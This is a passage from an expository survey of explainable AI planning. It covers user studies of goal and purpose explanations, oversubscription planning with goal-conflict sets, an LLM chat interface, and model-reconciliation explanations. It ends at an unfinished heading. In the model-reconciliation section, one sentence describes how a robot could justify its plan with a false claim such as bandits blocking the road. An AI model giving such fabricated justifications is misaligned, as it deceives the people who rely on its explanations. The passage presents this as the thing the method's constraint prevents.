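Two experiments compared people who received explanations of purpose with people who received none, and neither found a clear benefit.

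In *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (2014), Bercher, Biundo and colleagues used the proof method in an assistant that helps people connect a home theatre. Of 59 participants, 29 received only the instructions and 30 also received two explanations at fixed points. The longer explanation gave the purpose of a step, which was to get the video signal from the Blu-ray player to the television, and listed the cables and devices the signal would pass through. Participants rated how certain they were that their setup would work. The average was 4.66 out of 5 in the group without explanations and 4.50 in the group with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

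The score of 4.66 left little room for improvement, and some participants were certain even though they had forgotten cables. Participants could also have tested the real equipment by switching it on. Their comments on the explanations were mostly positive, but they had not asked for them, and the researchers concluded that systems should be careful about volunteering explanations.

For his study, Winikoff recruited adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and randomly gave them full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. He excluded 57 of the 161 responses for failed attention checks or inconsistent answers about trust, leaving 104.

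Contrastive explanations received higher trust ratings than full ones. On a five-point scale, their medians were 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, while the medians for full explanations were between 3.0 and 3.2. The evidence was stronger for the robot (p = 0.009) than for the drone (p = 0.04). However, the group without explanations gave medians of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from those for either kind of explanation. Nor did the two kinds differ in how people rated their quality or level of detail. People felt they understood the system better with contrastive explanations in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence after six tests.

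In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less convinced that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation (p of about 0.01 in both). These scenarios were the robot flipping a pancake with a spatula and the drone heading for a charging station. Contrastive explanations showed no such harm, but they also showed no significant benefit over giving no explanation.

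Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complicated. They also stated the obvious. In all three pancake scenarios the robot told people that it wanted to make pancakes, which is the kind of statement Fox and colleagues warned about. Mistakes in the wording may also have hurt the drone's trust rating. In two scenarios where it was delivering supplies, the full explanation cited the task of guiding the responder instead. As in the home theatre study, people got the explanations without asking for them, so neither experiment shows how they work for someone who wants to know.

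At the end, all participants saw both versions for each scenario and chose between them. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios, the full version in two others, and neither in the remaining two. The foil may partly explain these mixed preferences. "I did this because I have a spatula" answers someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake, but it leaves out that the first side was done, which matters to anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at all.

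The explanation of the drone's trip to the charging station probably had the same problem. The drone had accepted a request to guide a responder, and its battery was low. The contrastive explanation was that it flew to the station instead of charging because it was not at the station yet. Most readers would rather have asked why it was leaving the responder, which is a question about which of two goals should take priority. The short version did not even give the low battery as a reason.

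## Why does a plan pursue some goals and drop others?

A drone that leaves a responder to recharge cannot do everything people want from it at once. Oversubscription planning deals with tasks like this, where there is not enough time, fuel or energy to achieve every goal.

*Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) defines oversubscription planning tasks with two kinds of goal and a budget. Every plan must meet the hard goals and keep the total cost of its actions within the budget, but it may leave soft goals unmet. For the rescue robot, the cost can be energy and the budget can be the battery's charge. Delivering the kit, taking the photo and returning to base can all be soft goals.

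Usually each soft goal also has a numerical utility, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest total. Eifler doesn't use utilities, because users often can't state their preferences so exactly or haven't formed them yet. She gives the example of space mission planners, whose years of experience are hard to turn into a formula. Her method shows users which goals exclude each other and lets them choose for themselves.

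### A battery with 9 units

Suppose the robot's battery holds 9 units instead of 30. The table gives the least energy that each combination of goals requires.

| Goals | Cheapest way | Energy | Possible with 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Stay at the base | 0 | Yes |
| Kit | Road to the site | 3 | Yes |
| Photo | Drive to the lookout, take the photo | 5 + 1 = 6 | Yes |
| Kit and return | Road both ways | 3 + 3 = 6 | Yes |
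| Kit and photo | Road to the site, on to the lookout, photo | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | Yes |
| Photo and return | Lookout, photo, back to base | 5 + 1 + 4 = 10 | No |
| All three | Road to the site, lookout, photo, back to base | 3 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 10 | No |

The robot can't meet all three goals because the photo and the return conflict, whether or not it delivers the kit. Going to the lookout by way of the site uses 5 units, the same as driving there directly, so the delivery adds nothing to the trip for the photo.

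A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can meet together, although every smaller subset can be met by some plan. Here the only one is {photo, return}. The set of all three goals is also unsolvable, but it isn't minimal, because removing the kit goal still leaves an unsolvable set.

A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal makes the remaining goals achievable, when removing only part of the set would not. The robot's problem has two such sets, {photo} and {return}. Without the photo, the robot can deliver the kit and come home using 6 units. Without the return, it can deliver the kit and take the photo, but it ends at the lookout with 3 units, one fewer than it needs to drive home.

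Every correction set must contain at least one goal from every minimal unsolvable subset. If it missed one, all the goals in that subset would remain, and no plan can achieve them together. Conversely, if a set contains at least one goal from each subset, removing it leaves goals that a plan can achieve together. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set, so the minimal correction sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal unsolvable subsets.

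With one conflict this is almost trivial, but a weaker battery makes it more interesting:

| Battery | Minimal unsolvable subsets | Minimal correction sets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | None | None needed |
| 6 to 9 | {photo, return} | {photo} or {return} |
| 3 to 5 | {photo}; {kit, return} | {photo, kit} or {photo, return} |
| Under 3 | {photo}; {kit} | {photo, kit} |

With 5 units, for instance, the robot can't even reach the lookout and take the photo, and it can't both deliver the kit and come back. Any correction must drop the photo and either the kit or the return.

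### Answering "why no photo?"

Eifler builds her explanations into the iterative planning process that Smith proposed in 2012. The user picks some soft goals that the next plan must meet, and the planner produces a sample plan. The user asks about goals the plan misses, changes the selection and tries again.

Let Q be the missing goals that the user asks about and M the soft goals that the sample plan meets. The program takes every minimal unsolvable subset C made up only of goals from Q and M, removes the goals in Q and keeps the smallest results:

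answer(Q) = min { C \ Q : C is a minimal unsolvable subset and C ⊆ Q ∪ M }

Here "min" discards any set that contains another set in the list. To get Q, the user must give up at least one goal from each set that remains.

Suppose the coordinator has a 9-unit battery and insists on the kit and the return. The plan takes the road both ways, and she asks why it doesn't include the photo. The only conflict is {photo, return}. Removing the photo from this set leaves {return}, so she would have to give up the return to get the photo.

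The program should word its answer differently in two cases. The first is when a goal is impossible on its own. With a 5-unit battery, the robot can't take the photo at all, so removing the photo from its conflict leaves an empty set, and the program should answer that no plan can include a photo. The second is when the list of sets is itself empty. If the coordinator had insisted only on the kit, the plan might stop at the site, even though the robot could still go on to take the photo with 9 units. The photo would then be missing only because she did not ask for it. Eifler's planner plans for the goals that the user insists on, and it meets other goals only by chance or because meeting the required ones also meets them.

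The answers cover all possible plans. Eifler contrasts this with the approach of Krarup and colleagues, who compare the original plan with one alternative that meets the user's request. The two plans may differ in ways unrelated to the request.

Soft goals can also describe how a plan should proceed, for example which of two deliveries comes first. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) uses a delivery task with a soft goal that the red truck avoid the road between a café and a packing station. A user can ask why the plan doesn't avoid that road, and learn that avoiding it would mean using different trucks for two packages. Listing the preference as a soft goal turns what looks like a question about an action into a question about goals, so the boundary between the two depends partly on how the user sets up the task.

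### Finding the conflicts

The obvious method is to test sets of goals with a planner. Many sets don't need their own test, because a plan that meets several goals also meets any selection of them, and if no plan meets a set, no plan meets any set that contains it. For the 9-unit battery, a program can start with all three goals, find that they are impossible together and then test the three pairs. Two pairs work, and between them they include all three goals, so four tests are enough to classify all eight sets. Starting with no goals and adding them one by one would take seven tests here, but it tends to need fewer when the budget is tight and even small sets fail.

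Each test is a separate planning problem, so one of Eifler's methods first computes a compact description of every state reachable within the budget, then checks whether any of them satisfies the goals in question. Another method explores the reachable states once and records the largest combinations of soft goals, skipping states that cannot lead to a new combination. For the robot, the largest combinations are kit and photo, and kit and return. The goals missing from each combination form a minimal correction set. The program can then recover the conflicts, which are the smallest sets that contain at least one goal from every correction set.

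Finding conflicts between goals can take a very large amount of computation in the worst case. Deciding whether goals conflict is PSPACE-complete, like deciding whether a plan exists, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The number of conflicts can also grow exponentially with the number of goals.

Eifler tested the methods on 1,443 tasks from planning competitions, with budgets of 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the lowest known cost of meeting every goal. With 30 minutes per task, the best versions of the one-pass method found all conflicts in 1,119, 880 and 719 tasks respectively. Of the tasks her programs solved at all three budgets, half had fewer than seven conflicts, but one had 74,613.

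She also compared her programs with a leading oversubscription planner, which only has to find one largest achievable set of goals. It solved 29 more tasks than her best program at the largest budget, but 57 and 54 fewer at the two smaller ones. So listing every conflict is about as hard in practice as finding one best selection. The program can list the conflicts before the user arrives and then answer at once, as long as the soft goals stay fixed. For a single question, it can instead treat the requested goals as hard and compute only the conflicts that remain.

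### Do people choose better goals with these answers?

Eifler and Hoffmann first tried the method with six planning researchers, three of whom could ask questions and get explanations. Each soft goal in a delivery task was worth one to three points, and participants had up to ten attempts to find an achievable selection with a high total. The three with explanations all reached 9 points. The other three, including one who gave up halfway, averaged 7.3. Six people are too few to show much. Eifler and Hoffmann acknowledge that using points contradicts the idea that users can't put numbers on their preferences, but the participants had no stake in the deliveries and needed something to aim for.

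Eifler's thesis reports a much larger study with people recruited through Prolific. The study used three tasks: delivering packages, organising a family's afternoon and planning a Mars rover's work. Each task had 13 or 14 soft goals worth points. Participants had up to 30 minutes and could earn a bonus for a high total. Neither the planner nor the explanation program used the points. Participants were randomly assigned to a version with or without questions. The analysis included 50 people per group for each task, except the family task's question group, which had 70. Many people took part in more than one task.

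The group with explanations had the higher average score throughout all three tasks, but the size of the benefit varied:

- In the family task, the difference was statistically significant at 9, 18 and 30 minutes (p = 0.01 each time).
- In the delivery task, the groups were level at first, and the difference became significant after about 15 minutes.
- In the rover task, the difference was not significant, and the groups had almost converged by the end (p = 0.88).

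The exclusions weaken this evidence. Eifler removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, but applied no equivalent test to the other group. In all, she excluded 31 of the 139 newcomers with explanations and 5 of the 92 without. If the people who asked nothing were the least motivated, removing them would have raised the explanation group's average even if the answers did not help.

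Participants rated the explanations at about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness, but they were not significantly more confident than the other group about which goals were compatible. They asked questions more often when the goals they selected were impossible to achieve together (in 57 to 71 per cent of cases) than when they had a plan (51 to 53 per cent).

The group without explanations could say what they would have liked to ask. Goal conflicts came up in 16 per cent of their answers, and the planning model in 14 per cent. One question about the model was whether a truck could leave a package somewhere for another truck to collect.

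### Asking in ordinary language

In these tools, users clicked on a goal and got back a list of conflicting goals. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, put language models between the user and the program that computes the conflicts. Their system has four language-model agents, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini:

- The question suggester proposes one to three questions that fit the current situation.
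- The question translator works out what kind of question the user has asked and which goals it concerns.
- The goal translator turns a new wish, such as never taking the children shopping, into a formal goal.
- The explanation translator puts the computed answer into words and handles follow-up questions.

The system recognises six kinds of question, which the researchers collected in interviews at a manufacturing company. If the selected goals are impossible, users can ask why, or how to fix the problem. If there is a plan, they can ask why it misses a goal, what would happen if they insisted on that goal, whether the goal is possible, and how to achieve it. The system uses the minimal unsolvable subsets to answer "why" questions and the minimal correction sets to answer "how" questions.

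In one example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. The current plan includes the match. When the parent asks how to find time to cook, the question translator classifies this as a "how" question about dinner. The conflict program finds the correction set that keeps dinner and returns the match as the goal to drop. The explanation translator then turns this result into a reply telling the parent to cancel the match.

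Only the middle step, which finds the conflicts and corrections, is guaranteed to be correct for the given planning model, because a planning program has searched for plans and ruled them out. The language models can still pass that program the wrong question or distort its answer. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 user questions by hand and found that the translator had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. They did not measure whether the summaries of the answers were correct. The interface shows users its interpretation of their question before answering, so they have a chance to notice a misreading.

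The researchers leave planning to a dedicated program because they consider language models unreliable at complex planning. That reason is weaker now that Gemini 3.1 Pro has found more valid plans than the best classical planner in the test by Corrêa and colleagues. But a conflict between goals means that no plan can achieve them together, and finding valid plans doesn't prove that. To confirm that the photo and the return are incompatible, a program has to rule out every plan that might combine them.

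Fouilhé and colleagues compared the chat with a version that offered fixed questions and template answers. They recruited 131 people from Prolific and gave 66 the chat and 65 the templates. Both groups worked on a harder family task with 19 goals, 224 minimal unsolvable subsets and 313 minimal correction sets. Participants had 15 minutes to find a selection of goals worth as many points as possible, up to 27. The researchers switched off the goal translator so that everyone worked on the same goals.

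| Result | Chat | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The scores did not differ significantly. Chat users asked half as many questions, but one question, such as whether any other goal would fit, could trigger many queries. The system made an average of 41.7 queries per person. About 62 per cent of chat users' questions came from the suggester. Chat users rated the explanations significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task easier.

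In the chat group, people who asked more questions scored higher (r = 0.33, p = 0.007), but there was no such link in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the chat helps users who engage with it. It could equally mean that more motivated people both ask more and score higher. So far there is evidence that people find the chat more helpful, but not that it leads them to better selections. The study had no group without explanations.

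### What a conflict leaves unexplained

A conflict such as {photo, return} explains why the robot can't achieve both goals, but not why the plan kept one rather than the other. This matters little in Eifler's setting, because the person asking has usually chosen the goals herself. It matters more to a responder who sees a drone fly off to recharge and wants to know who decided that charging came first. An answer would need to give a priority, a utility or the name of the person who made the selection.

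The conflict also doesn't explain why the two goals are incompatible. The reason is in the planning model, and Eifler can compute it by loosening constraints until the conflict disappears. For the robot, one more unit of energy would make both goals achievable.

The purpose of the goals is missing. BDI agents can trace a goal to the one above it in their goal-plan tree, but they can't do this for the top goal. The robot's planner receives only the condition that there must be a photo. Perhaps an engineer wants it to check whether a bridge near the lookout is still standing. If the coordinator knew that, she could ask somebody at the bridge, drop the photo goal and let the robot come home.

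## Do people ask about goals more than about actions?

A coordinator who doesn't know what the photo is for has good reason to ask about the robot's goals. Miller suggested that such questions may be more common for planners than for classifiers. His suggestion is easy to confuse with the claim that people like answers that cite goals. "Why did the robot load the kit?" is a question about an action, even if the best answer is that the goal requires the kit at the site, so someone could ask only about actions and always want answers that cite goals.

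The two claims need different evidence. Some user studies collect people's questions, while others ask people to rate or rank answers.

### Questions about three plans

Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people animations of three plans. In the first, a family had to cross a river by boat under certain restrictions. In the second, trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages, and in the third, a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants, none of whom had a background in planning, rewatched each animation until they ran out of questions. They wrote down 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, 6 were "what" questions and 5 were "how" questions.

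The researchers then sorted the questions by fact and foil. This table combines their three types of question about timing:

| Question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan, rather than not? | 75 |
| Why does the plan use A at this point, rather than B? | 35 |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 |
| Why does A happen at this time, rather than at another? | 14 |
| Why does A come before B, rather than after it (or the reverse)? | 10 |
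| Anything else | 17 |

The first five rows add up to 151 questions about particular actions, or 90 per cent of the total. The table has no row for goals, so any questions about them must be among the remaining 17. Some of those had little to do with any plan. One participant asked why a square in the animation changed colour, and another wondered why they still expected the AI to make "a human logical decision".

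The participants had little need to ask about goals, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that people ask about actions and not goals. The researchers described each scenario in detail because they wanted to know what people ask when they know the planning model well. They don't say whether the descriptions stated the goal, but it is hard to explain a river-crossing puzzle without mentioning that everyone has to get across.

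The instructions also steered people towards actions. For the second and third videos, which produced 101 of the questions, participants could ask only about decisions or actions in the plan. They could ask anything about the first video, and 65 of their 67 questions about it were still "why" questions. This is good evidence that people want to know why, but the statistical test compared "why" questions with "what" and "how" questions, and did not compare questions about goals with questions about actions.

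A goal might be the right answer to many of these questions. In the largest group, with 75 questions, the foil is that the action doesn't happen, so a causal chain that ends in a goal is often a complete answer. Such a chain is less likely to help with the 35 questions that name an alternative action. If Miller's "questions about goals" include every question that a goal would answer, this study supports his claim much more strongly than the table suggests.

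### Questions for household robots

In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger set of 1,893 questions from 100 people. Participants watched videos of robots doing chores such as folding clothes or cooking, and read lists of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They then wrote questions they thought the robot should be able to answer. One of the researchers sorted these into 12 categories and 70 subcategories.

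The largest category, at 21.4 per cent, was questions about details of what the robot had done, such as which ingredients it had put in a salad. Questions about the robot's abilities made up 12.6 per cent, and questions about how well the task had gone made up 10.7 per cent. "Why" questions came fourth, at 9.8 per cent. Only 16 questions were about which goal the robot was pursuing.

That number is too low as a measure of interest in goals, because several other subcategories also concern them:

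| What people asked | Number |
|---|---|
| Which goal the robot pursued | 16 |
| Why it did not do an additional task | 21 |
| How it decided which task had priority | 19 |
| How it decided on details of the goal, such as where toys belong | 33 |
| How it decided which objects were part of the goal | 24 |
| How it knew details of the goal, such as when to feed the cat | 33 |
| How it knew that it had achieved a goal | 35 |

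These add up to 181, or about 9 per cent. (The counts for all subcategories add up to 1,948, presumably because some questions fit two of them, so the percentage uses that total.)

Only the first three rows, with 56 questions, are clearly about what the robot is trying to achieve or why it puts one goal ahead of another. Most of the other rows are about details that a person's instruction would leave open. If someone tells a household robot to tidy up, the robot has to work out where each toy belongs. The rescue robot's planner doesn't choose where the kit ends up, because the site is part of its goal.

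Of the "why" questions, 143 asked why the robot did something, why it didn't do something else instead, or why it did things in a certain order. Questions about actions therefore outnumber questions about goals by more than two to one on the narrow count, but there are more questions about goals on the broad one. The exact numbers also depend on how one person read the questions. A second person sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79 per cent.

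Wachowiak and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it was that a robot could answer each of their questions. "Why" questions had the second-lowest average of the 12 categories, at 3.58. Questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something, had the highest, at 4.01. The category "How did you know?" averaged about 3.95, and more than half of its questions were about goals. This suggests that people care about some questions about goals, but the researchers did not report ratings for the subcategories. Even the lowest-rated category averaged more than 3.5, so the low rank of "why" questions does not mean that people consider them unimportant.

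The study's method limits what the counts can show. Participants had to think of questions that a robot should be able to answer, which is different from needing an answer. They also saw each robot do its task only once, whereas an owner might stop asking about abilities after a week and start asking about odd decisions. The videos came from public demonstrations in which a person controlled the robot remotely or the robot followed a learned policy, so the robots were not necessarily planners.

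### People ask about what they don't know

Few people asked what the robot was trying to do, probably because the videos made its goal clear. The clips lasted 35 seconds on average, and each showed one self-contained chore, such as folding a T-shirt.

In the same study, the way a scenario was presented affected what people asked. The written scenarios listed the robot's activities in a few short lines, such as cleaning the dishes and then the windows. After reading them, people asked about details of what the robot had done in 36 per cent of their questions, compared with 16 per cent after the videos, which had already shown those details.

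People's questions also varied with their experience of robots. The 76 people with little experience asked about such details in 23.3 per cent of their questions, and the 24 with more experience in 15.7 per cent. The experienced group asked more often how the robot had made a decision or would handle a problem. The coordinator at the rescue base, who sees new plans every day, may therefore ask different questions from someone watching a robot for the first time.

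Krarup and colleagues mention two older studies that fit this pattern. In one, by Penney and colleagues, people assessed a program that played the computer game StarCraft. More than 70 per cent of their questions were "what" questions, probably because the game hides much of what is going on. In the other, by Haynes, Cohen and Ritter, people operating an unfamiliar simulation tool mostly asked for definitions.

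If people ask about what they don't know, they should often ask about goals when a system has many goals, or when its goals change or conflict. The rescue robot in Miller's example meets at least the first condition. There is some evidence for this from oversubscription planning, where goals conflict. In Eifler's study, participants who couldn't ask questions were more likely to say they would have liked to ask about goal conflicts than about the planning model, though the difference was slight.

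The chat system built by Fouilhé and colleagues is weaker evidence. Its users asked about goals all the time, but every type of question it recognises is about goals, and the language model that suggests questions is instructed to name the user's goals and help the user find the best combination of them. This makes it hard to tell what people would have asked on their own. The interviews behind the list of question types are better evidence, because they suggest that people who have to balance goals at work want to ask about them.

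### Do people like answers that cite goals?

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied explanations of driving. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with one blue car whose behaviour needed explaining. In one, the car slows down before a corner because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians.

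In the first of two studies, 54 people watched seven animations each and wrote explanations in their own words. The researchers told them where the car was going and gave them three different prompts for an explanation:

- The teleological prompt asked why the car took these actions over different ones to reach its goal.
- The mechanistic prompt asked how the situation influenced the car to take these actions.
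- The counterfactual prompt asked for changes to the situation that would make the car act differently.

In the second study, 382 other people rated the resulting 986 explanations. Each person rated 13 explanations of the same scene on five-point scales. The researchers averaged the ratings of how detailed, complete and satisfying each explanation was to get a quality score.

Explanations from the teleological and mechanistic prompts scored slightly higher than those from the counterfactual prompt. The estimated advantage was 0.09 for the teleological prompt (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13) and 0.10 for the mechanistic prompt (0.05 to 0.14). So people who had to explain the car's behaviour by its goal did not write better explanations than people who had to explain it by outside influences.

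The case for goals looks stronger in another part of the results. Raters also judged how much each explanation was about the car's goals, desires or intentions. This judgement predicted quality better than anything else the researchers measured, including how much the explanation mentioned other road users, the road layout or traffic laws. This was true for all three prompts, so even mechanistic explanations scored higher if they seemed to be about goals.

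However, the same person judged both things at the same time. Someone who likes an explanation may rate everything in it more generously, which would create a link even if goals did not improve its quality. The raters, unlike the writers, also did not know where the car was going, so an explanation that mentioned the destination told them something new. Someone who had typed the destination into the car might care less about hearing it.

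These results are also hard to translate into the levels of a planner. One of the best-rated mechanistic explanations cited two pedestrians waiting to cross and the sharpness of the turn. For a planner, both would be facts in the planning model, not part of the search. The teleological explanations could include any purpose, and the researchers designed several scenes, such as one where the car overtakes a slow driver, to bring out reasons about saving time. "To get there faster" is a purpose in ordinary language, but in a planner it would be an optimisation criterion. In addition, 73 per cent of the explanations contained at least two of the three types.

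The study does show clearly how naturally people describe machines in terms of purpose. When the researchers asked people only to describe what the car did, 38 per cent of the descriptions included phrases such as "waited to" or "in order to". Half of the writers believed that the car was self-driving and the other half were not told this, but the two groups' explanations did not differ significantly in how much they were about goals or how good they seemed to raters.

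### Goals compared with beliefs

Two other studies separated goals more cleanly from facts about the situation. Both used robots with a tree of goals, like the BDI agents discussed earlier, and compared the goal directly above an action with the belief that triggered it. A planner would store most of these beliefs in the starting state of its planning model.

*Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017) found that adults were significantly more inclined than children to prefer that a robot explain its actions by its goals rather than its beliefs. The robot was a small humanoid that helps children manage type 1 diabetes, and the researchers presented pairs of its explanations to 19 children and 19 adults. For example, the robot tells a child which blood sugar reading counts as too low. It could explain this by its goal, to teach the child to recognise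 and treat low blood sugar, or by its belief that the child doesn't know which readings are too low.

Adults preferred goals more often than children did, but this doesn't mean they preferred goals most of the time. The adults were also parents of children with diabetes and had a particular interest in what the robot was designed to teach.

*The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (Kopecka, Such and Luck) had a much larger sample of 468 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read descriptions of 28 actions by a household robot, each with one explanation, and rated how useful the explanation was from 1 to 7. Every participant saw seven explanations of each type, so the total score for each type could range from 7 to 49.

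| Type of explanation | Median total |
|---|---|
| Goal and belief together | 42 |
| Belief | 38 |
| Goal | 36 |
| The action repeated in other words | 20 |

Goals were far more useful than a repetition of the action, but the small difference between goals and beliefs was not statistically significant. The researchers then subtracted each person's score for the repeated action from their other scores, to allow for people who rate everything highly. After this, beliefs scored significantly higher than goals. But the subtraction can't change the gap between one person's scores for beliefs and goals. The new result presumably comes from running the test on three types of explanation instead of four, so it is not much of a reason to favour beliefs.

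A likely reason goals did no better is that people can often guess them. Kopecka and colleagues point out that a goal is usually easier to infer from an action than a belief is. In one of their examples, a robot has prepared a meal, and most people will assume that it wants somebody to eat. The robot's belief that it was close to mealtime is less obvious, and it also explains why the robot cooked at that moment. Explanations with both a goal and a belief still scored higher than those with only a belief, so a goal can be worth mentioning as part of a longer answer.

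### When the goal is already known

Winikoff and Sidorenko tested a case in which a goal could add very little. Participants imagined that they were about to go home and that a smartphone assistant had just bought them a bus ticket. This surprised them, because they usually walked or cycled. They then ranked five explanations made up of different combinations of four elements. The table shows how much each element changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation:

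| Element | Content in the example | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing | The bus is the quickest way home, and the assistant believes that speed matters most to you. | 11.0 |
| Belief | There was no bicycle, and there was money for a ticket. | 2.3 |
| Desire | The assistant wanted to let you catch the bus. | 1.7 |
| Link | You need a ticket to go by bus. | 0.3 |

Valuings were by far the most popular element. Goals, which appear here as desires, made an explanation somewhat more popular, and the difference between goals and beliefs was not significant. The most popular explanation combined beliefs and valuings and did not mention a goal.

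This makes sense because the participants already knew that they were going home and that they could have walked or cycled instead. They would therefore learn little more from "I wanted to let you catch the bus" than from the ticket. They still lacked the reason for choosing the bus over the alternatives, which the valuing gave them. In a planner, "the bus is quickest" would be an answer at the level of the optimisation criterion.

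The figures come from a single scenario with five explanations, so they won't apply to every case. Only the longest explanation contained a link, so people may have disliked its length more than the link. But the study gives a good example of a question about an action for which a goal is a poor answer, even though people don't object to hearing about goals in general.

All four studies of answers measured people's opinions. Gyevnar and colleagues note that an explanation can satisfy people without helping them predict what the machine will do next, so the answers about goals that people prefer may not be the ones they learn the most from.

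### The comparison with classifiers

Miller's suggestion compared planners with classifiers, but none of these studies collected questions about a classifier. He could still be right even if only 3 per cent of questions about a planner concern its goals, because the figure for a classifier could be 1 per cent.

So his suggestion remains plausible but untested. The stronger claim, that people ask about goals more than about actions, has little support unless "goals" includes questions about how a robot fills in the details of its task. There is better evidence that people like to hear about goals, but mainly when they don't already know them, and usually together with a fact about the situation or a reason for the choice.

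Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by showing people two programs from the same rescue operation, one that sorts photos of buildings by damage and one that plans the robot's trips, and letting them ask any questions. Half the participants would learn each program's purpose beforehand and half would not. It would also help to give some participants a planner with a single fixed goal. If they rarely asked about goals for that planner too, the number of goals would explain Miller's difference better than whether a program plans or classifies.

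## When does the answer lie in the planning model?

A robot's plan can surprise even people who know its goals, because they may be wrong about the world or about what the robot can do. Suppose the planner minimises energy and rubble blocks the road between the base and the site. The robot loads the kit, drives to the lookout and on to the site, drops the kit, returns to the lookout, takes the photo and drives home. The coordinator at the base thinks the road is open, so she asks why the robot left in the wrong direction.

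| Plan | Energy | In the planner's model | In the coordinator's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road to the site, then lookout and base | 3 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 10 | Impossible | Optimal |
| To the site and back through the lookout | 5 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 14 | Optimal | Valid, but 4 units too many |
| Tunnel to the site, then lookout and base | 9 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 16 | Valid | Valid |

"The road is blocked" is a sufficient answer. It rules out the 10-unit plan, and no remaining plan uses less energy than the robot's.

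### Correcting the user's model

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a general method. The program looks for corrections to the user's model that would make the robot's plan optimal in that model too. In this paper, "model" also covers the goal and the cost of each action.

Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the best plan in M. An explanation is complete if the corrected version of the user's model, M̂, satisfies

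C(π, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

In the coordinator's original model, the left side is 14 and the right side is 10. Once she knows about the rubble, both are 14.

Every correction must agree with the planner's model. Otherwise, as Chakraborti and colleagues point out, a system could deceive people with corrections that are false according to its own model. For example, the robot could justify its plan just as well with the false claim "Bandits have occupied the road."

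The coordinator may also hold false beliefs that have nothing to do with her question. Say she thinks the photo takes five minutes, when it takes one. The paper defines four kinds of explanation, which treat this second mistake differently:

| Kind of explanation | Contents | For the coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the two models | The road is blocked, and the photo takes one minute. |
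| Plan patch | Differences about the actions in the plan | The photo takes one minute. |
| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | The road is blocked. |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal and keep it so after any further corrections | The road is blocked. |

The plan patch doesn't address the question because the robot's plan doesn't include a drive along the road. The photo's duration doesn't matter as long as the planner ranks plans by energy, so neither minimal explanation includes it.

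The two minimal kinds of explanation can differ, as Chakraborti and colleagues show with the Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. It has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this wonders why the plan includes tucking the arm, and "moving requires a tucked arm" is a minimally complete explanation. But if she later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will seem to lack a step, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

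The minimally monotonic explanation avoids this problem with two corrections: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso. This explanation is longer but doesn't contain the shorter one. Once she has both corrections, nothing else she learns about the planner's model can make the plan look wrong.

### Searching through models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program lists the features of each model, such as "the road is open at the start" or "moving requires a tucked arm". It starts with the user's model and changes features to match the planner's, trying single corrections first, then pairs, then larger sets. After each change it checks whether the robot's plan has become optimal, and it stops at the first success. To save time, it begins with corrections to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the user would expect. In the coordinator's case,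 the drive by road is an action in the expected plan.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction. It starts with the planner's model and puts the user's mistakes back in to find the largest set in which no combination of mistakes would make the plan suboptimal. The explanation corrects all the other mistakes.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning tasks, deleting conditions and effects at random to create the user's model. In four block-stacking tasks and four rover tasks, the models differed in ten ways, but a complete explanation took only one to three corrections. In four delivery tasks with five differences, it took four or five.

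The search can be slow because each check requires solving a planning problem. For one block-stacking task, the time rose from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the test for optimality with simpler checks, but it can stop too early. In two of the delivery tasks, it returned three corrections when five were needed.

Several explanations can also be equally short. In their later survey, Chakraborti and colleagues cite evidence that users value some of these more than others, so counting corrections isn't always enough to choose between them.

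Correcting facts about the world doesn't help if the disagreement is about the optimisation criterion. A coordinator who knows about the rubble but assumes that the planner minimises time would expect the tunnel plan, which takes 21 minutes, while the robot's plan takes 32. Krarup and colleagues note that model reconciliation still applies if the criterion counts as part of the model. Even so, this coordinator needs to learn how the planner ranks plans, rather than more facts about the roads.

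### Do the corrections convince people?

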